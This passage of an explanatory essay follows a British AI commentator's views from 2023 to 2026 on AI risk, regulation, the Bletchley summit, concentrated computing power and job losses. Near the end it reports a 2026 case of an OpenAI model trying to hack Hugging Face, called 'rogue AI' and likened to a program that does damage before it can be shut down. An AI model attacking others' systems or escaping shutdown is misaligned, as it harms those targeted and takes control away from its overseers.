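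Liakata's views were closest to Rogoyski's. She agreed that people should discuss and reduce the risk of extinction, but thought the most severe and immediate risks came from "human shortsightedness". Like him, she named fake content and job losses, and she dismissed HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, much as he dismissed Skynet. She was gloomier about job losses, fearing an "irrevocable increase in social inequalities" if nobody planned for retraining, while he expected people to find new careers. She also worried that people would lose the habit of thinking for themselves, and that a few big technology companies would gain too much knowledge and power. The closest Rogoyski came to this last worry was to mention the "winner takes all" prize for those who dominate AI.

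Hendrycks told the BBC that present and future risks "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically", and that dealing with some of today's problems could help with many of tomorrow's. How far that is true depends on the problem. Making developers pay for the damage their systems do would give them a reason to be careful about both a biased hiring tool and a dangerous future model. But retraining people who have lost their jobs does nothing to stop an engineered pandemic. Rogoyski's main worry, the economic shock, is therefore one of the harder cases for Hendrycks's argument, since most of the remedies are employment policies that leave the AI unchanged.

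### Why he did not want to stop AI

After describing these dangers, Rogoyski wrote, "The problem is that we don't want to stop development of AI." He said AI was speeding up drug discovery, catching financial fraud, improving the diagnosis of disease and helping to develop better batteries, and he asked whether readers would want to do without those benefits.

He had tried to sign the pause letter two months earlier. The two positions are compatible because the pause would have covered only the most powerful new models, so hospitals could have kept using software to read scans and banks could have kept using it to look for fraud. His four examples are therefore a strong argument against stopping all AI but a weak one against pausing the largest models. To argue against a pause, he would have needed to name benefits that only the next generation of large models could bring.

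Some of the benefits are hard to separate from the dangers. Drug-discovery software was first on his list of benefits, and it was also the BBC's example of a tool that people could turn into a weapon. AI helps banks detect fraud and helps fraudsters imitate a customer's voice. A regulator often can't ban a dangerous technology without losing its benefits too.

### Hard rules and an "AI Incident"

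Rogoyski called AI regulation "really hard" and gave several reasons. AI moves quickly, so rules can be out of date by the time they take effect. The prize for dominating the field is so large that any country that holds back will worry about a rival winning it. Rules also have to work worldwide without losing the technology's benefits.

Thomas added that countries don't trust one another with extreme power, and that it is hard to tell whether somebody is developing AI in secret. That makes an agreement difficult to enforce even if every government wants one. Cohn said governments should start planning for much more powerful AI immediately, because planning for nuclear war and disease takes long and complicated negotiations. OpenAI had recently suggested that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, to oversee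 superintelligence.

Rogoyski had no proposal in May. He wrote that people knew AI was powerful, but "What we don't yet know is what to do about it." He was relieved that the British government had finally noticed it was out of step with other countries. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of major AI companies the week before, and told reporters he wanted people to "be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". The government had changed its tone more than its policy, as its plan was still the 2023 White Paper that Rogoyski had called misjudged.

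Rogoyski wrote that an "AI Incident" might be needed before governments would act together. He didn't say what would count, but it would have to be serious enough to alarm rival governments and obvious enough for them to agree that AI was to blame. A cyberattack that shut down a country's banks might qualify. The economic shock that most worried him probably wouldn't, because jobs would disappear company by company and each employer could give a different reason. Governments did meet that November, without such an incident.

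## November 2023 to 2026: binding controls, concentrated power and later events

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The week before, Rishi Sunak gave a speech on AI and officials published a paper on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Rogoyski commented on the speech and the summit. In May he had written that nobody yet knew what to do about AI, but by the autumn he had a clearer idea of what he wanted from governments.

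### Unaligned machines and bad people

Rogoyski thought the officials' paper was a good summary, though he disliked mixing messages about existential threat with those about economic opportunity. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, he wrote that large language models had brought people "a step closer to creating truly intelligent machines" and that this called for caution. He said powerful AIs had to be aligned to human interests (roughly, to reliably do what is good for people), but "nobody knows how to do that yet".

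This partly explains why machines designed by other machines would do anything people didn't want, which he hadn't explained to Sharpe. If engineers don't know how to give a machine the right aims, they can't count on it to pass the right aims on to the next one. He still didn't say how such a machine would get the power to do great damage.

Others in the round-up were more confident. Stuart Armstrong said his company, Aligned AI, had made "substantial progress" in getting AI to follow human intent in unfamiliar situations, though he had a commercial interest in saying so and did not claim to have solved the problem. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath said his team's research showed that language models did not develop reasoning abilities unexpectedly as they grew, so people could use them without fearing hidden dangers. Rogoyski's caution has held up better than this reassurance,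 because developers soon found a way to improve reasoning without relying on size alone, by letting a model do more computation while working out its answer. Luo Mai of Edinburgh, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new AI Chatbot DeepSeek* of January 2025, said the Chinese company DeepSeek had used this method for "challenging reasoning tasks".

Later in the same comment, Rogoyski wrote that criminals, terrorists and hostile states would find ways to misuse AI, and added, "The problem isn't AI, it's bad people." This makes it more likely that "malicious AI" in his May comment referred to a tool used by people. But it fits poorly with what he had just said about alignment, because an AI with the wrong aims could do harm even if everyone who built and used it meant well.

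He also accepted a danger he had left out in May, that AI might give terrorists the information to make new weapons. He saw two difficulties with filtering out such information. The technical one is that a medical student and a poisoner may ask about a toxin in the same words. The other is deciding who chooses what people may know.

Sunak had announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models. Rogoyski welcomed it, especially its promise to publish its evaluations. He said he would judge it by whether it got access to AIs from the United States, China and elsewhere, could evaluate them quickly, and could "actually influence global deployments". The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because even if the institute quickly finds a serious fault in a model, the company may be free to release it anyway.

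### The Bletchley Declaration

At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement that AI carries serious risks and that governments should work together on them. Rogoyski welcomed it in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, but said it "falls short of binding arrangements" to control the kind of AI that companies were building so quickly. He thought the British and American safety institutes were a sensible step, but feared that AI would have moved on by the time they were running properly.

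Rogoyski wanted controls created "technically and legislatively, ideally in international accord". He gave no examples, but the two kinds depend on each other. A law that requires safe models achieves little if nobody can test for safety, and companies can ignore even a good test unless the law requires them to pass it.

Much of the rest of his comment reported what delegates had said. Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's AI taskforce, had shown how much more powerful he expected AI to become in 2024, so Rogoyski concluded that control had to go beyond "good intentions and fine principles". He credited Vera Jourova of the European Commission with saying that the debate should cover risk and benefit together, and he clearly agreed. The United Arab Emirates had called for unfamiliar forms of governance that could keep up with the technology. He found it "interesting" that China stressed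 open source, and he described a growing consensus that AI should not further concentrate wealth and power. Those last remarks show what he noticed at the summit, and his own views on open source and the concentration of wealth and power are clearer elsewhere.

Marc de Kamps, a machine learning researcher at Leeds, thought a moratorium on risky AI would be "impossible to enforce". He expected no international consensus on how it should work, and he saw no technical way to separate risky from useful technology. He was glad that the government had not declared any research off limits.

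This is a stronger objection to the pause letter than to what Rogoyski asked for in November. A binding rule could require every developer using more than a certain amount of computing power to submit its model for safety testing, so nobody would have to sort useful models from risky ones in advance. But Nicole Wheeler of Birmingham pointed out a problem for any such rule in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*. Someone could build a specialised model for designing DNA or proteins on a personal computer, and even an expert might not be able to tell whether its designs were harmful. She still favoured international agreements but warned that compliance would be hard to check.

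The view closest to Rogoyski's came from Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He noted that the declaration gave AI developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be transparent. He took this as a sign that governments were keeping to voluntary regulation, which he thought "very likely to be insufficient". He contrasted the declaration with the executive order President Biden had just issued, which used existing American law, including the Defense Production Act, to place binding requirements on companies.

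Several others thought the summit focused on the wrong systems. Elena Simperl of King's College London said AI in use for the past ten years was already causing harm, and Anthony Cohn considered deepfakes and biased outputs more urgent than artificial general intelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge strongly supported the declaration but warned that work on frontier risks must not take attention from these harms. Rogoyski objected instead to the declaration's lack of force, which would matter just as much if governments turned to older systems.

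### Who can afford to compete

Rogoyski's worry about concentrated power began with the cost of training AI. He told Archives of IT in March 2023 that the computing power used for training doubled every three and a half months and had grown 300,000-fold in ten years, so few firms could compete.

Those two figures are inconsistent. Growth of 300,000-fold takes slightly more than eighteen doublings, which at three and a half months each is about 64 months, or just over five years. Ten years at the same rate would have meant growth of roughly 20 billion-fold. If the 300,000-fold growth did take ten years, the doubling time was about six and a half months. OpenAI had published both figures in 2018 for the period since 2012, so Rogoyski probably remembered the numbers correctly but applied them to too long a period.

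The slip hardly affects his argument, because even the slower rate of growth far outpaces any likely fall in prices. If the cost of a calculation halves every two years, it falls to one thirty-second after ten years, and a training run 300,000 times as large still costs over 9,000 times as much. A university department that could afford the first run could not afford the second. Heba Sailem of King's College London made the same complaint after Bletchley, saying that universities lagged far behind industry in the size of models they could train.

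In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would buy 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $10.5 billion at the average price of about $30,000 given by Futurism (2024). He wanted to build artificial general intelligence and make it open source, so that anyone could download and adapt it. Rogoyski told The Guardian that there were "deep and complex arguments" about open-sourcing current models, and that doing it with artificial general intelligence "could be world-saving or catastrophic". He wanted such decisions made by international consensus, "not in the boardroom of a tech giant".

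Open release is an obvious remedy for concentrated power, since it gives the technology to people who could never afford to train it. It also permanently removes control, because a company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers but cannot recall copies from other people's machines. Wheeler had warned in October that nobody could track how people used those copies. Rogoyski left open whether the benefit was worth the risk, but he objected to company boards making that decision. Without an international body to make it, though, the decision stays with them.

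A year later DeepSeek released a model that competed with the best American ones and let anyone download it. Lukasz Piwek of Bath said DeepSeek had trained it on about 2,000 Nvidia chips in 55 days for around $6 million, whereas similar American models often used 16,000 chips or more. He compared the $6 million with the tens of billions that American firms spend, but the first figure covers one training run and the second covers whole companies' budgets. Cohn said nobody had independently confirmed the cost.

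DeepSeek still counts against the strong form of Rogoyski's claim, because a company outside the small group of American leaders had nearly caught up despite restrictions meant to deny it the best chips. The weaker form still holds. At the price Futurism gave for Meta's chips, 2,000 of them would cost about $60 million, which a well-funded company could afford but almost no university could. Deepak Padmanabhan of Queen's University Belfast welcomed DeepSeek as a challenge to commercial dominance, but pointed out that anyone hoping to train a rival with its code would still need huge datasets and a lot of computing power.

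Governments can also pay for computers. At Bletchley, Rogoyski noticed a "throwaway line" from Jourova that the EU would offer companies free use of high-performance machines, and thought this could attract a lot of talent to Europe. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 promised more public computing too. But Rogoyski had already written in October 2023 that companies were spending more than any individual government could, and that Britain had "very limited sovereign control" over frontier AI. He returned to that problem in a 2026 paper on export controls, written with Alan Woodward.

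By September 2025 he was also worried about cultural power. He wrote that a few Silicon Valley companies were training AI on biased, Western-centred data, and that societies could drift towards a "monoculture" as people used it to analyse, report and teach. Competition from China makes a single worldwide culture less likely, but it does not make the models neutral. Cohn noted that DeepSeek's model would not produce answers that broke Chinese government restrictions.

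### Where the next experts will come from

That warning appeared in a comment mainly about jobs. In *AI's growing impact on jobs and the coming talent void* (2025), Rogoyski responded to a Microsoft study of the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect. The study, like earlier ones, found that physical jobs such as nursing were the safest and jobs such as interpreting and sales the most exposed.

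He called this approach "a bit one-dimensional" because it compared today's jobs with what AI might do and ignored how the jobs would change. He suggested that AI might take over a simple sales call, while a complicated sale would still need someone who understood the customer, with AI helping. He also thought well-educated workers, who looked the most exposed, were the most likely to adapt.

In March 2023 Rogoyski had reassured writers that a publisher using AI would still need a human editor. Two and a half years later, he was worried about entry-level jobs. He said companies were taking an "AI dividend" by not hiring graduates, and would later find a "talent void" where their experts and managers should have been. He asked how anyone could become an editor without having had to write, or a finance chief without having done basic accountancy.

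The argument works because each company gains by leaving training to others. An accountancy firm that stops hiring trainees saves their salaries this year, and in ten years it can try to hire experienced accountants from its competitors. If most firms do the same, there will be few to hire. No single firm can fix this by training people itself, because its rivals can poach them. Rogoyski had written in October 2023 that companies replacing workers should support their retraining, but that would not help graduates who had never been hired.

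He gave no figures for graduate hiring, and a fall in hiring could have other causes, such as a weak economy. The talent void cannot be tested yet, because graduates who were not hired in 2025 would not be missed as managers until 2035.

He also warned of "progressive de-skilling", in which people rely on a machine's thinking and lose the ability to challenge it. Maria Liakata had raised a similar fear in the May 2023 round-up, but he had not. De-skilling makes the black box problem worse, because a bank that can't see why its system refused a mortgage needs staff who can at least recognise a bad decision.

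This is a much slower danger than the one he described in May 2023, when he feared a shock like Covid or the war in Ukraine. By December 2026 AI had caused nothing on that scale. He based his fear on the speed of adoption, which is easier to defend. *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026), published by AIhub, a website where AI researchers write for the public, describes 2025 as the year AI moved from testing to deployment in important sectors around the world. Fast adoption without a crash suggests that economies can absorb more than he feared, but it does not refute him, because his warning was conditional.

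### Governments after Bletchley

International agreement went backwards in February 2025, when Britain and the United States declined to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting that growth should come before safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. LBC reported in *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* that Downing Street denied following the Americans and said the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". Three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, regretted the outcome in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*.

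Rogoyski was right that Bletchley's good intentions would not be enough. But he had hoped for an international accord, and de Kamps was more accurate in expecting no consensus. President Trump later overturned Biden's executive order, which had been Trager's example of binding rules. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, which is a good argument for the legislation Rogoyski wanted.

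Europe did better on binding controls. After the Bletchley summit, Nello Cristianini suggested that the most concrete steps might come from the EU's AI Act. AIhub says AI regulation around the world began to move into enforcement in 2025.

Britain put more effort into growth. Its action plan aimed to build data centres, train tens of thousands of specialists and bring AI into public services. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the government had also given regulators mandates to support growth. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the government’s AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that regulators could lose credibility if people did not see them putting the public first. The government had asked these same regulators to handle AI in its 2023 White Paper, and by mid-2025 it still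 had no law covering the development of frontier models.

Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Michael Rovatsos of Edinburgh had predicted before Bletchley that it would concentrate on "very specific national security threats" and do little about the power of big technology companies, and the new name fits that prediction. Britain's record is mixed on Rogoyski's own tests of access and influence over releases. Pinsent Masons credits Britain with pioneering safety testing and international partnerships, which is progress towards access. Its influence over releases is more doubtful while companies cooperate by choice.

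A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence and security think tank, urges the British government to prohibit superintelligence and lead other countries in doing so. Rogoyski did not call for a ban in any of his comments between 2023 and 2025, although his view that nobody knows how to align powerful AI is one of the better reasons to want one.

Rogoyski had suggested in May 2023 that governments might need an "AI Incident" before they acted together. A possible example came in 2026, when an OpenAI model tried to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. In a discussion that AIhub (2026) published in November, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University thought "rogue AI" was a fair description "in some sense". Dietterich compared it to a program that damages someone's files before they can shut it down, and noted that some old computer viruses probably still survive on the internet.

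Dietterich's comparison doesn't fit Rogoyski's line about bad people very well, because a program can run out of control when someone who means no harm starts it without a reliable way to stop it. Rogoyski's 2023 demand that individuals answer for AI's mistakes fits the case better. But an attempted attack on one company is a small trigger for joint action, and rival governments could easily leave it to OpenAI and Hugging Face to sort out.
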